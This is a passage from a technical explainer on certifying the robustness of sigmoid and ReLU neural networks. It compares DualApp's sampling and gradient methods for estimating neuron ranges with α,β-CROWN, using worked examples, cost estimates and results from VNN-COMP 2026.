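| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Over the tested budgets, the error also fell at a faster rate, so Liu and colleagues slightly understate the result when they describe it as an improvement in the constants but not in the scaling. The rate still got worse with each added link, though, and eight dimensions is far fewer than 784. Their lower bound covers only independent samples, so it doesn't limit methods that use earlier results or the network's gradient to choose each input.

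## The gradient method: one directed step for each neuron

Random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel in a neuron's weighted sum. The gradient method avoids this by moving every pixel in whichever direction raises the neuron's pre-activation, and then moving them all the opposite way. The algorithm that Xue and colleagues give takes a network, an input x₀, a distance ε and a step length a. It repeats these steps for every hidden neuron:

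1. Compute the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation at x₀. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the pre-activation rises as that pixel rises.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), and call the resulting list η.
3. Form the two inputs x₀ − aη and x₀ + aη. If a coordinate has left the perturbation region, clip it to the region's edge.
4. Run both inputs through the network as far as the neuron. Store the pre-activation from x₀ − aη as the lower end p of the inner range, and the one from x₀ + aη as the upper end q.

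The method uses the signs of the gradient because the perturbation region is a box. Each pixel can move by up to ε independently of the others, so a pixel with a small gradient has as much room to move as one with a large gradient. If the pre-activation is linear in the pixels, it reaches its maximum when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Moving each pixel by a instead takes the pre-activation a/ε of the way from the middle of its range to the maximum, regardless of the number of pixels.

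The same step is well known as an attack on classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method takes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to an image and adds ε times the sign of that gradient to the image. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Because the model is linear before its final sigmoid, no other change within the box could have raised the error rate further. The gradient method for neuron ranges uses one neuron's pre-activation instead of the training loss, steps in both directions, and usually takes steps smaller than ε.

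Goodfellow and colleagues also compared training on directed changes with training on random ones. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### What the step costs

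Each neuron needs three passes through the part of the network before it: one backward pass for the gradient and two forward passes for the new inputs. (The gradient also requires a forward pass at x₀, but all the neurons can share it.) For a neuron in layer i, a pass takes on the order of k₁k₀ + … + kᵢkᵢ₋₁ steps, where kⱼ is the number of neurons in layer j and k₀ the number of inputs. Layer i has kᵢ such neurons, so the total is on the order of

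k₁(k₁k₀) + k₂(k₁k₀ + k₂k₁) + k₃(k₁k₀ + k₂k₁ + k₃k₂) + …

In the fully connected network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, a pass takes between 78,400 and 118,400 multiplications, depending on the layer. Three passes for each of the 500 neurons take about 148 million multiplications, compared with 118 million for a thousand random inputs. By this count, the gradient method always needs fewer multiplications than a thousand random inputs if the network has fewer than 333 hidden neurons. But its number of multiplications rises faster with network size than that of random sampling, because a wider network needs more multiplications per pass and has more neurons that need passes.

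The gradient at x₀ doesn't depend on ε, so a verifier that tries 15 values of ε to find the certified radius can compute the signs once and repeat only the forward passes.

### The small network from its centre

In the small network, x₀ is (0, 0) and ε is 1. The sigmoid's slope at zero is 0.25, so the gradients are easy to work out:

- For x₅ = σ(x₁ + x₂) + 3σ(x₁ − x₂), the gradient is (0.25 + 0.75, 0.25 − 0.75) = (1, −0.5).
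- For x₆ = −σ(x₁ + x₂) + 2σ(x₁ − x₂), it is (−0.25 + 0.5, −0.25 − 0.5) = (0.25, −0.75).

Both gradients have the signs (+1, −1), so the upward step for both neurons goes towards the corner (1, −1). A full step reaches that corner, where x₅ is 3.142, its exact maximum, and x₆ is 1.262, just below its maximum of 1.266. A step of 0.45 stops at (0.45, −0.45), where x₅ is 2.633 and x₆ is 0.922. Both values are about 55% of the way from the middle of the neuron's range to its upper end. The share is more than 45% because the sigmoid flattens out, so the first half of a full step gains more than the second.

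### What a single step can miss

The full step misses the maximum of x₆ because of curvature. At the centre, raising x₁ raises x₆. At the corner (1, −1), the gradient is about (−0.04, −0.46), so raising x₁ lowers x₆. The sign of this effect changes about 88% of the way along the step, but the method uses only the gradient at x₀ and takes the full step to the corner.

The error here is tiny, but large networks may be less linear along the step than this example suggests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the success of the sign step to networks being nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks whose output consists of linear pieces, and found significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The gradient at x₀ may therefore be less reliable in the direction the method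 uses than in a random one.

Local optima can cause larger errors. Consider a neuron with one input x between −1 and 1 and the pre-activation 2σ(8x − 6) − σ(4x). Its slope at x = 0 is −0.96, so the upward step goes left, and a full step to x = −1 gives a value of −0.018. The true maximum is 0.780, at x = 1, which is where the downward step ends. The algorithm therefore stores 0.780 as the neuron's minimum and −0.018 as its maximum. The printed algorithm doesn't prevent this reversal, but taking the smallest and largest of all the values reached, including the one at x₀, would fix it. The certificate is sound either way. With a step of 0.45, the stored range is [−0.69, −0.14], which is in the right order but much narrower than the true range.

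A small gradient doesn't shorten the step, because the method discards the gradient's size. A slope of 0.00001 produces the same step as a slope of 1. The step fails only where an entry of the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen with a sigmoid in single-precision arithmetic, where σ(z) rounds to 1 once z exceeds about 17 and the usual formula for its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), returns zero. If every path from a pixel to the neuron goes through such a sigmoid, the step leaves that pixel unchanged. This is probably rare in trained networks, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that people carefully tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly out of the flat parts of the curve.

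### More steps and more starting points

Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step. At each point, it computes a new gradient, takes a step of length α and clips the result to the region. For x₆, one extra step is enough to reach the true maximum of 1.266. From the corner (1, −1), a step of 0.2 moves x₁ back to 0.8, while clipping keeps x₂ at −1.

Extra steps help with curvature but can still lead to the wrong local maximum. On the one-input neuron above, repeated small steps from x = 0 climb only to −0.018. Restarting from a random point would reach 0.780 about a third of the time, when that point lies to the right of the neuron's minimum near x = 0.36.

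It is less clear how much restarts help on real networks, and the evidence concerns the loss of whole classifiers, not single neurons. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't rule out isolated maxima with much larger values.

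Later evaluations found some benefit from restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. Even three random starts per input made the attacks in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) succeed more often on all the image sets tested.

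An attacker needs to search only once per image, but a verifier would have to search twice for every hidden neuron. Taking twenty steps in each direction requires about 80 passes per neuron instead of three, and using ten starting points would raise that to about 800. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) instead draw the step size at random. They found that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size, and that randomising it gave better results than the standard attack and required no extra computation.

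Better searches would bring the inner ranges closer to the true ones, but the experiments with different step lengths suggest that this often wouldn't tighten the certified bound.

### The best step is about half of the full one

Xue and colleagues tried 20 step lengths, from 0.05ε to ε, on networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The certified radius was largest at a step length of around 0.45ε on every network. The running time hardly changed, as expected, since a long step takes the same three passes as a short one.

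The vertical axes of three of the plots span about 3%, 1% and 4% of the radius, so the step length has little effect. It still matters much more than the number of random samples, which changed the radius by less than 0.2%. Wu and colleagues found the same peak in 2022 and acknowledged that other settings might be even better.

The peak conflicts with Xue and colleagues' explanation that the gradient method gives good results because it computes more precise inner ranges. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons, whose pre-activations are linear in the pixels. On this network, lengthening the step brings the inner ranges closer to the true ones, until a full step makes them exact. Yet the certified radius falls once the step exceeds about 0.45ε.

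### Why the widest inner range is not the best guide

Neither DualApp paper explains the peak, so the explanation here is an inference from the shape of the sigmoid and from the small network. It starts with the upper line for x₆, which touches the curve at the upper end of the inner range. A nearly exact inner range puts this point at 1.266, and a step of 0.45 puts it at 0.922. Both tangents are valid on the whole outer range, [−0.399, 1.398]. Their heights are:

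| z | −0.266 | 0.5 | 1.266 | 1.398 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.434 | 0.622 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Tangent at 0.922 | 0.474 | 0.630 | 0.785 | 0.812 |
| Tangent at 1.266 | 0.517 | 0.649 | 0.780 | 0.803 |

The tangent at 0.922 is slightly looser at the right end but lower everywhere left of 1.10. At the neuron's minimum, −0.266, it halves the gap to the curve.

The better tangent for a neuron depends on the neuron's value at the input that determines the bound. With the 0.45 step, the upper bound on the output y₁ comes from the corner (1, 1), where x₅ is 2.381, and the lower bound comes from (−1, −1), where x₆ is 0.881. These values are much closer to the values the short step reaches (2.633 and 0.922) than to the true maxima (3.142 and 1.266). The next table shows the effect on y₁, whose true range has length 0.265. It uses the closer first-layer lines from the earlier calculation, with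 slope 0.204.

| Step | Upper end for x₅ | Upper end for x₆ | Bound on y₁ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.500 | [0.038, 0.425] | 0.387 |
| 0.25 | 2.367 | 0.745 | [0.044, 0.421] | 0.376 |
| 0.45 | 2.633 | 0.922 | [0.047, 0.423] | 0.376 |
| 0.7 | 2.907 | 1.104 | [0.046, 0.439] | 0.393 |
| 1 | 3.142 | 1.262 | [0.043, 0.461] | 0.418 |

A step of 0.45 overestimates the range of y₁ by about 42%, compared with 58% for a full step. A step of 0.25 does equally well, so this example supports a medium step but doesn't single out 0.45.

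The same reasoning is consistent with the theorem that NeWise's end tangents are the best choice in monotone networks, where all the neurons reach their maxima at the same input. In most trained networks, an input that maximizes one neuron leaves others well below their maxima, so the best touching points tend to lie between the middle of the range and the end.

The soundness check may partly explain why the peak is so close to 0.45ε. On the outer range [−2, 2], the safe tangent touches the sigmoid at 0.92, which is 46% of the way from the middle of the range to its end. If the neuron is linear in the inputs, every step shorter than 0.46ε fails the check and produces the same safe line. Longer steps produce flatter tangents, which are closer to the curve only near the end of the range. This threshold rises towards 50% for narrower ranges centred on zero and is about 38% for [−4, 4]. Lengthening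 the step to about the threshold therefore doesn't loosen the bounds for such neurons, and it may tighten them for neurons whose ranges lie to one side of zero.

A full step loses more on some networks than on others. On one with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons, it loses at most about 1%, judging by the plot's axis. On the one with 50 hidden neurons, a full step gives the same lines as NeWise, so the radius would be about 9% smaller than with random samples.

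If the tangent points matter more than the ranges, a verifier could choose them by their effect on the output. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) does this by searching over settings that are shared across the network but give each neuron its own tangent point. The search keeps the settings that give the highest lower bound on the output. The step length a is also a shared setting, so a verifier could tune it for each network instead of fixing it at 0.45ε.

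## Tightness and runtime measured on the same networks

Xue and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 sigmoid networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional. Half classify MNIST digits and the other half Fashion MNIST clothing. DualApp verified each network twice, once with inner ranges from 1,000 random inputs and once with those from a gradient step of 0.45ε. These settings had done best in the two parameter sweeps. The certified radius was found with a 15-step bisection search.

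The gradient method gave a larger radius than random sampling on all 16 networks. It was faster on the simple fully connected networks and slower on the convolutional ones.

The gradient method almost certainly gives the larger radius, since it did so on all 16 networks. If neither method had an advantage, that would happen only about once in 65,000 times. The search is also precise enough to detect small differences, since halving an interval of length 0.05 fifteen times leaves about 0.0000015. The size of the advantage is harder to establish because Xue and colleagues published the comparison only as charts without printed values.

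### The size of the gap

The parameter-sweep plots allow only a rough comparison, because their axis ranges are readable but their individual points are not. The ranges are narrow, and a well-chosen gradient step certifies a radius at most about 1% larger than 1,000 random inputs do. A badly chosen step certifies a smaller radius than random inputs do, so switching to the gradient method without tuning the step could worsen the bound.

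One percent of a certified radius of 0.05 is 0.0005. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about an eighth of one level on the usual 256-level scale. Image files can't store values between levels, so about seven times out of eight a 1% larger radius would cover the same image files.

The gap could be wider on larger images, such as those in CIFAR-10, because random inputs cover a smaller share of a neuron's range on those images, while a gradient step covers the same share. The direct comparison didn't include CIFAR-10, so nobody has measured whether this affects the certified radius.

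### Conflicting reports on speed

Wu and colleagues made the same comparison in 2022, also on eight fully connected and eight convolutional networks. They too found a larger radius with the gradient method on every network, but the method was slower on all of them, including the small fully connected ones.

Their paper also contradicts itself. In the introduction, they describe sampling as faster and the gradient method as more precise, which matches their measurements. But in the list of contributions they credit sampling with the better performance, and when introducing the two algorithms they call the gradient method more efficient but less precise. Both statements would match the measurements if the method names were swapped, so they are probably slips.

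The change in the speed results between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain, and neither paper discusses it. Wu and colleagues considered the gradient method's slower runtime consistent with the time complexity of the two algorithms. Their formulas do give that order for large networks, but they give the opposite order for small ones.

### Where the break-even lies

Let N be the number of hidden neurons, C the number of multiplications in one pass through all the hidden layers, and Cᵢ the number in a pass that stops at layer i. With kᵢ neurons in layer i, the two methods need the following numbers of multiplications:

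- **Monte Carlo method:** nC for n random inputs
- **Gradient method:** 3(k₁C₁ + k₂C₂ + …), because each neuron needs three passes

No Cᵢ is larger than C, so the gradient method needs at most 3NC multiplications. Dividing by nC gives

gradient cost / Monte Carlo cost ≤ 3N / n.

The papers' formulas omit the constant 3, as is usual for time complexity, and give a ratio of at most N/n. With a thousand random inputs, the constant matters for networks with a few hundred neurons.

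For the fully connected network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the papers' formulas give a ratio of 0.42, so the gradient method should be faster. With three passes per neuron, the ratio is 1.25, so it should be slower. But reusing the gradients at x₀ for all 15 values of ε lowers the average to just over two passes per neuron for each ε, and the ratio to 0.86. The two methods' runtimes are close enough on a network of this size that which one is faster can depend on such details of the code. A change of this kind in the code between 2022 and 2023 might explain the conflicting results, though neither paper mentions one.

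The smallest MNIST convolutional network that Wu and colleagues compared with other verifiers is well past the break-even point. Its listed 8,690 neurons match three layers of 3 × 3 filters with 3,380, 2,880 and 2,420 neurons, plus ten outputs. For the 8,680 hidden neurons, N/n is 8.7 and 3N/n is 26, but an exact count gives a ratio of 13.5 because passes to the earlier layers are shorter. This agrees with both papers' finding that the gradient method is slower on convolutional networks.

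It doesn't have to be slower, though. A neuron in the third layer of this network depends on a patch of only 7 × 7 pixels, so most of the computation in a full pass doesn't affect it. The next table gives multiplications, in millions, for a single value of ε and without reusing gradients. In its last column, each pass computes only the earlier neurons that the target neuron depends on.

| Network | Hidden neurons | 1,000 random inputs | Gradient, full layers | Gradient, relevant patch only |
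|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers of 100 | 500 | 118 | 148 | 148 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 8,680 | 269 | 3,640 | 27 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 14,560 | 534 | 11,340 | 569 |

On the four-layer network, restricting the passes in this way would reduce the gradient method's work to a tenth of what random sampling needs. On the eight-layer network, the two would need about the same amount of work, because the patches for the last layers grow to 15 × 15 pixels. Random sampling can't be sped up similarly, since each of its passes already serves every neuron. The gradient method's slow results on convolutional networks are therefore probably due to an implementation that runs full layers for each neuron, not to a limit of the method.

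Random sampling can also take less computation, since a few hundred inputs work almost as well as a thousand. With 300 inputs, the gradient method is certain to need fewer multiplications only on networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, rather than 333.

### What sampling costs compared with the outer range alone

A verifier saves more time by omitting the inner range than by using the faster way to estimate it. Wu and colleagues compared the Monte Carlo version of DualApp with four verifiers that use only the outer range: NeWise and VeriNet, both described earlier, DeepCert and RobustVerifier. DeepCert, an earlier tool by two members of the same group, divides the possible positions of the range on the curve into five cases. RobustVerifier is an older tool based on linear programming.

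They averaged the certified radius over 100 images from each data set, with 1,000 random inputs per image. These are the results for the MNIST convolutional networks with sigmoid activations:

| Layers | Gain in radius over NeWise | DualApp's time | Average time of the other four | Extra time per hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.12% | 14.70 s | 0.98 s | 1.6 ms |
| 5 | 2.96% | 20.13 s | 2.67 s | 1.6 ms |
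| 6 | 3.45% | 25.09 s | 4.86 s | 1.6 ms |
| 8 | 19.38% | 34.39 s | 11.89 s | 1.5 ms |

DualApp took 15 times as long as the others on the four-layer network but only 2.9 times as long on the eight-layer one. Its extra time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of neurons. Bound propagation time grows faster as layers are added, because each layer requires a new backward calculation. It grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. Sampling therefore takes a smaller share of the total time in deep networks.

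Wu and colleagues write that the extra time "can be ignored compared with the improvement". This is hard to accept for the four-layer network, where almost 14 more seconds increased the radius by 2%. In about 4 seconds, a user could instead run all four of the other verifiers and keep the largest radius for each image, which would also be certified because all four are sound.

DualApp's advantage over the best of the four on each network is small. It ranges from 0.2% to 4.2% on 15 of the 17 sigmoid networks, with a median of 2.1% over all 17. The largest improvement that Wu and colleagues report, 71.22%, is over RobustVerifier, usually the weakest of the four.

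Both exceptions have eight layers. On MNIST, DualApp was clearly worth the time. Its radius was 19.38% larger than the best competitor's, and it took 34 seconds, while running all four competitors would have taken 48. On Fashion MNIST, with the same architecture, NeWise certified a larger radius than DualApp, 0.14551 compared with 0.14119. Wu and colleagues explain this loss by the theorem that NeWise's lines are the best possible for monotone networks, but they don't report checking whether this network is monotone. They also observe that DualApp's advantage generally grows with depth, but the two eight-layer results differ too much to support a firm conclusion about deep networks.

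Xue and colleagues left the Fashion MNIST result out of their table in 2023. They report that DualApp improves the certified radius by 10.64% on average, which is the mean of the other 64 comparisons, four verifiers on each of 16 networks. The omission hides DualApp's only loss, but including that network would raise the mean to 11.43%, because DualApp beat the other three verifiers on it by wide margins. The average is a poor guide to what a user would gain, because it counts weak competitors as heavily as strong ones. Against the best competitor, the mean improvement over the same 16 networks is 3.4%.

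On networks with tanh and arctan activations, DualApp's advantage depends heavily on the competitor. Across the 16 such networks in Wu and colleagues' main results, its radius was 21% to 43% larger than NeWise's but at most 3.3% larger than the best competitor's. On two of them, DeepCert's reported radius was identical to DualApp's. NeWise was the strongest competitor on 12 of the 17 sigmoid networks, but on none of these 16.

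### How far to trust the timings

Some measured runtimes aren't proportional to the amount of computation. Wu and colleagues verified sigmoid networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons on all three data sets. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST versions need the same number of multiplications per random input, yet DualApp took 7.10 seconds on one and 2.98 on the other. The CIFAR-10 version needs almost three times as many multiplications but took only 2.97 seconds. An arctan network listed with the same layers took 176.22 seconds on CIFAR-10.

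The bisection search takes the same number of steps for every network, so it doesn't explain these differences. They might come from other programs running on the machine, differences in the code for each activation function, or a mislabelled row. The 2022 and 2023 papers also give the same running times for the comparison with the other verifiers, although they name different machines. A twofold difference in speed between the Monte Carlo and gradient methods would therefore be weak evidence on its own. The speed ranking of the two methods on convolutional networks is more reliable, because both papers report it and the operation counts differ by a factor of more than ten.

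All of this evidence comes from one research group, which also developed two of the four competing verifiers. The networks are small by current standards. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST convolutional networks have five filters per layer, and the fully connected ones have at most 1,210 neurons. All the networks use S-shaped activation functions.

### Later work

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison by late 2026, or used either method to choose the lines in a sound verifier. Marzari and colleagues come closest, since they also estimate neuron ranges from random inputs, but their certificates hold only with a stated probability. The paper by Xue and colleagues, published at the software-testing conference ISSTA in July 2023, has three citations in Scopus, according to its publication record.

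Researchers seeking tighter bounds for sigmoid networks have mostly adjusted the lines that bound the sigmoid. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* reports that searching for better tangent points raised the average lower bound on the output by 25%. That gain is in the bound at a fixed ε, so it can't be compared with a percentage gain in the certified radius. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) also develops adjustable lines for the sigmoid.

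*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* argues against sampling when a verifier adjusts its lines many times, because a line built from samples must be proved sound again after every adjustment, which takes too long. This objection concerns methods that sample points on the activation function's curve. It applies less to DualApp, which samples inputs to the network and can check a new tangent with one comparison to the safe tangent's touching point. A verifier could therefore start from DualApp's tangents and adjust them further, but neither DualApp paper tests this.

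## Gradient descent on the relaxation instead of the input

Most gradient-based verifiers compute the gradient of the certified bound with respect to the slopes of the relaxation and adjust the slopes step by step to raise the bound, whereas DualApp's gradient method moves the input. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this optimization of the slopes, now known as α-CROWN, where α denotes the slopes. Plain CROWN chooses its lines by a fixed rule, so extra running time can't improve its bounds, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out.

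### One step for an unstable ReLU

A ReLU is unstable if the computed bounds on its input z allow both negative and positive values. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is then a valid lower bound on the ReLU, so the verifier has one free parameter, α, per unstable neuron.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons have the pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both range over [−2, 2]. The margin is

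margin = ReLU(z₁) − ½ReLU(z₂) + 1.2.

Its true minimum is 0.2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. For a lower bound, the first ReLU gets its lower line, αz₁, and the second gets its upper line, ½z₂ + 1. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ (α − 0.25)x₁ + (α + 0.25)x₂ + 0.7,

so the certified bound is 0.7 − |α − 0.25| − |α + 0.25|. If the verifier starts with α = 1, one iteration goes like this:

1. Compute the bound. It is 0.7 − 0.75 − 1.25 = −1.3, so the proof fails. The right-hand side reaches this minimum at x₁ = x₂ = −1.
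2. Compute the derivative of the bound with respect to α. At that input z₁ is −2, so the term αz₁ changes by −2 per unit of α.
3. Move α in the direction that raises the bound. With a step size of 0.3, the new value is 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.4.
4. If α has left the interval from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearer end. Here 0.4 is inside, so it stays.

The bound is now −0.1, which is still too low for the proof to succeed. The second iteration has the same derivative and takes α to −0.2, which step 4 resets to 0. This raises the bound to 0.2, the true minimum, and completes the proof.

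Step 4 is the "projection" in projected gradient ascent, and soundness depends on it. For example, the line −0.2z is not a valid lower bound on the ReLU, because at z = −2 it equals 0.4 while the ReLU is zero.

The derivative in step 2 is the neuron's value at the input that determines the bound. The best tangent in the sigmoid example also depended on this value. DualApp has to estimate it from an inner range, whereas α-CROWN gets it from the bound calculation.

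In a larger network, one backward pass through that calculation gives the derivatives for all the slopes. Slopes in early layers also affect the outer ranges of later neurons, so α-CROWN can optimise those ranges together with the final bound. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that this can give tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier, which keeps the ranges it started with. If the ranges were fixed, α-CROWN couldn't beat the linear program, because αz is a weighted average of the two lower lines 0 and z, and a linear program can use both directly.

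### Why stopping early is safe

For α between 0 and 1, αz never exceeds the ReLU, because it is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The three values in the example, −1.3, −0.1 and 0.2, are therefore all valid lower bounds on the margin. The verifier can stop after any iteration and keep the highest bound so far, though more iterations might have tightened it.

For smooth activation functions, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (June 2026) shifts each line back into a valid position after every change of slope, so these bounds are also valid at every step. The range of useful slopes differs from neuron to neuron. For one neuron with the LogLog activation, 1 − exp(−eᶻ), it is only 0.0571 to 0.1248. The paper's method, SLiR, therefore uses a sigmoid to map each free parameter to a slope within its neuron's range. On a LogLog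 network trained on MNIST, SLiR verified 32 of 100 images with this mapping and 24 when it adjusted the slopes directly.

Gradient search over inputs, which yields inner ranges for hidden neurons, also gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, since the minimum can't exceed the lowest margin the search finds. In the example, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 has a margin of 0.2, which equals the certified lower bound, so the minimum is exactly 0.2. When the two bounds differ, better slopes can narrow the gap by raising the lower bound, and better inputs can narrow it by lowering the upper bound.

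### Splitting neurons and finding counterexamples

Even with the best slopes, the bound can be negative when no input has a negative margin. The verifier then has to split the problem by treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases for a ReLU. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If both cases have positive bounds, the network is robust. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron. This branch-and-bound search can give a definite answer, but in the worst case it must check every combination of neuron states.

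β-CROWN adds the condition z ≥ 0 to bound propagation by subtracting βz from the lower bound, where β is any non-negative number. Within that case βz is never negative, so subtracting it can't make the bound false. Suppose that z = x, that x lies between −1 and 1, and that the lower bound on the margin is x itself. Ignoring the condition x ≥ 0 gives a minimum of −1, but with β = 1 the expression becomes x − x, and the bound rises to 0. For the case z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

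α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines these methods, adjusts α and β together by gradient steps. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case, and it can bound thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The tool can also split the input box itself, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts the number of smaller boxes it can process at once in the tens of thousands.

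In such tools, input gradients are useful for disproving robustness. Projected gradient descent searches for an input with a negative margin, and finding one ends the search without any splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in VNN-COMP 2026, runs an input attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some of the benchmarks leave out properties that plain CROWN can prove.

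Attacks miss some counterexamples. One benchmark in the competition contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for projected gradient descent to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### DualApp against α,β-CROWN in 2023

Xue and colleagues compared the Monte Carlo version of DualApp with α,β-CROWN and with ERAN, an older verifier that combines linear bounds with intervals. They tested 24 sigmoid and tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the first 100 test images from each data set and 1,000 random inputs per image.

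DualApp had a higher verified ratio in most cases, often much higher. On one fully connected MNIST network with sigmoid activations, its ratio was 12.79% higher than α,β-CROWN's at ε = 0.04 and 244.44% higher at ε = 0.06. Xue and colleagues attribute the growing lead to the outer ranges getting looser as ε increases, which makes the inner ranges more useful.

These percentages are relative, and with only 100 images one can work out the counts. A gain of 12.79% must mean 97 images against 86. A gain of 244.44% must mean 31 against 9, 62 against 18 or 93 against 27. The paper also reports a gain of 5,600% over ERAN on a CIFAR-10 tanh network, which means 57 images against one. DualApp did verify more images, sometimes many more, but the percentages grow mainly because the other verifier's count gets close to zero.

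The average verification times were similar for DualApp and α,β-CROWN, and each was faster on two of the four groups of networks:

| Networks | DualApp | α,β-CROWN | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3.81 s | 2.30 s | 14.39 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.09 s | 2.25 s | 3.30 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3.12 s | 4.46 s | 34.16 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.81 s | 0.88 s | 6.46 s |

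α,β-CROWN's times are suspiciously short. When it can't prove a property, it normally keeps splitting until it reaches a time limit, which was 100 seconds per image on several of the 2026 benchmarks. At the larger values of ε it left most images unproved on some networks, so a full search should have taken much longer than a few seconds on average. Most likely it did little or no splitting. If so, the experiment compared DualApp's lines with α-CROWN's lines, not with the complete tool.

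Even DualApp's lead in that comparison is slightly surprising, because a slope search can also reach DualApp's tangents and chords. A search that found the best slopes would do at least as well. The lead suggests that α-CROWN's search stopped too early or got stuck, perhaps after starting from poor slopes.

### Sigmoids and other activations since 2023

α,β-CROWN has since gained a branching method for general activation functions, GenBaB, which its developers published in 2024. Splitting a sigmoid's range doesn't make the curve straight, but each piece is shorter, so two lines fit it more closely. This addresses the kind of network on which DualApp had its lead.

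The SLiR paper measured α-CROWN without splitting on two networks from ERAN's collection, each with six layers of 500 neurons. It used 100 MNIST images and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). The table shows the number of images verified and the total time on four processor cores, before and after 20 gradient steps for each side of the output bounds. The SLiR rows use its exact version, which computes the intercepts from a formula.

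| | Sigmoid | Time | Tanh | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 | 16.3 s | 10 | 18.5 s |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33 | 3,185 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, starting lines | 29 | 205 s | 16 | 201 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 33 | 4,966 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

Optimisation doubled α-CROWN's count on the tanh network but took almost 200 times as long as using the starting lines alone, because each of the 40 steps took about five times as long as the whole first pass. The times would be much shorter on a graphics processor, though the steps would still take most of the time.

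The initial relaxation can matter more than the gradient steps that follow. α-CROWN has no purpose-built linear bounds for the activation function Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)), so it breaks the function into elementary operations and relaxes each one. On an MNIST network with Mish, it verified none of 100 images before optimisation and 6 after. SLiR, which relaxes the whole function at once, verified 63 before optimisation and 66 after.

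### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026. These are the results of the top four tools and SuperSimple in the regular track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
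| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks gets 100 points, so α,β-CROWN came close to the maximum of 2,400. Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck optimises ReLU slopes and splits neurons. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Tools that met the time limit earned no extra points for speed, but Ladner and colleagues list running times with each tool's start-up time subtracted. On the first 14 problems from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds. PyRAT was slightly faster on all 14, at 1.1 to 2.1 seconds, while Vibecheck took 3.3 to 4.4 seconds and NeuralSAT about 11.

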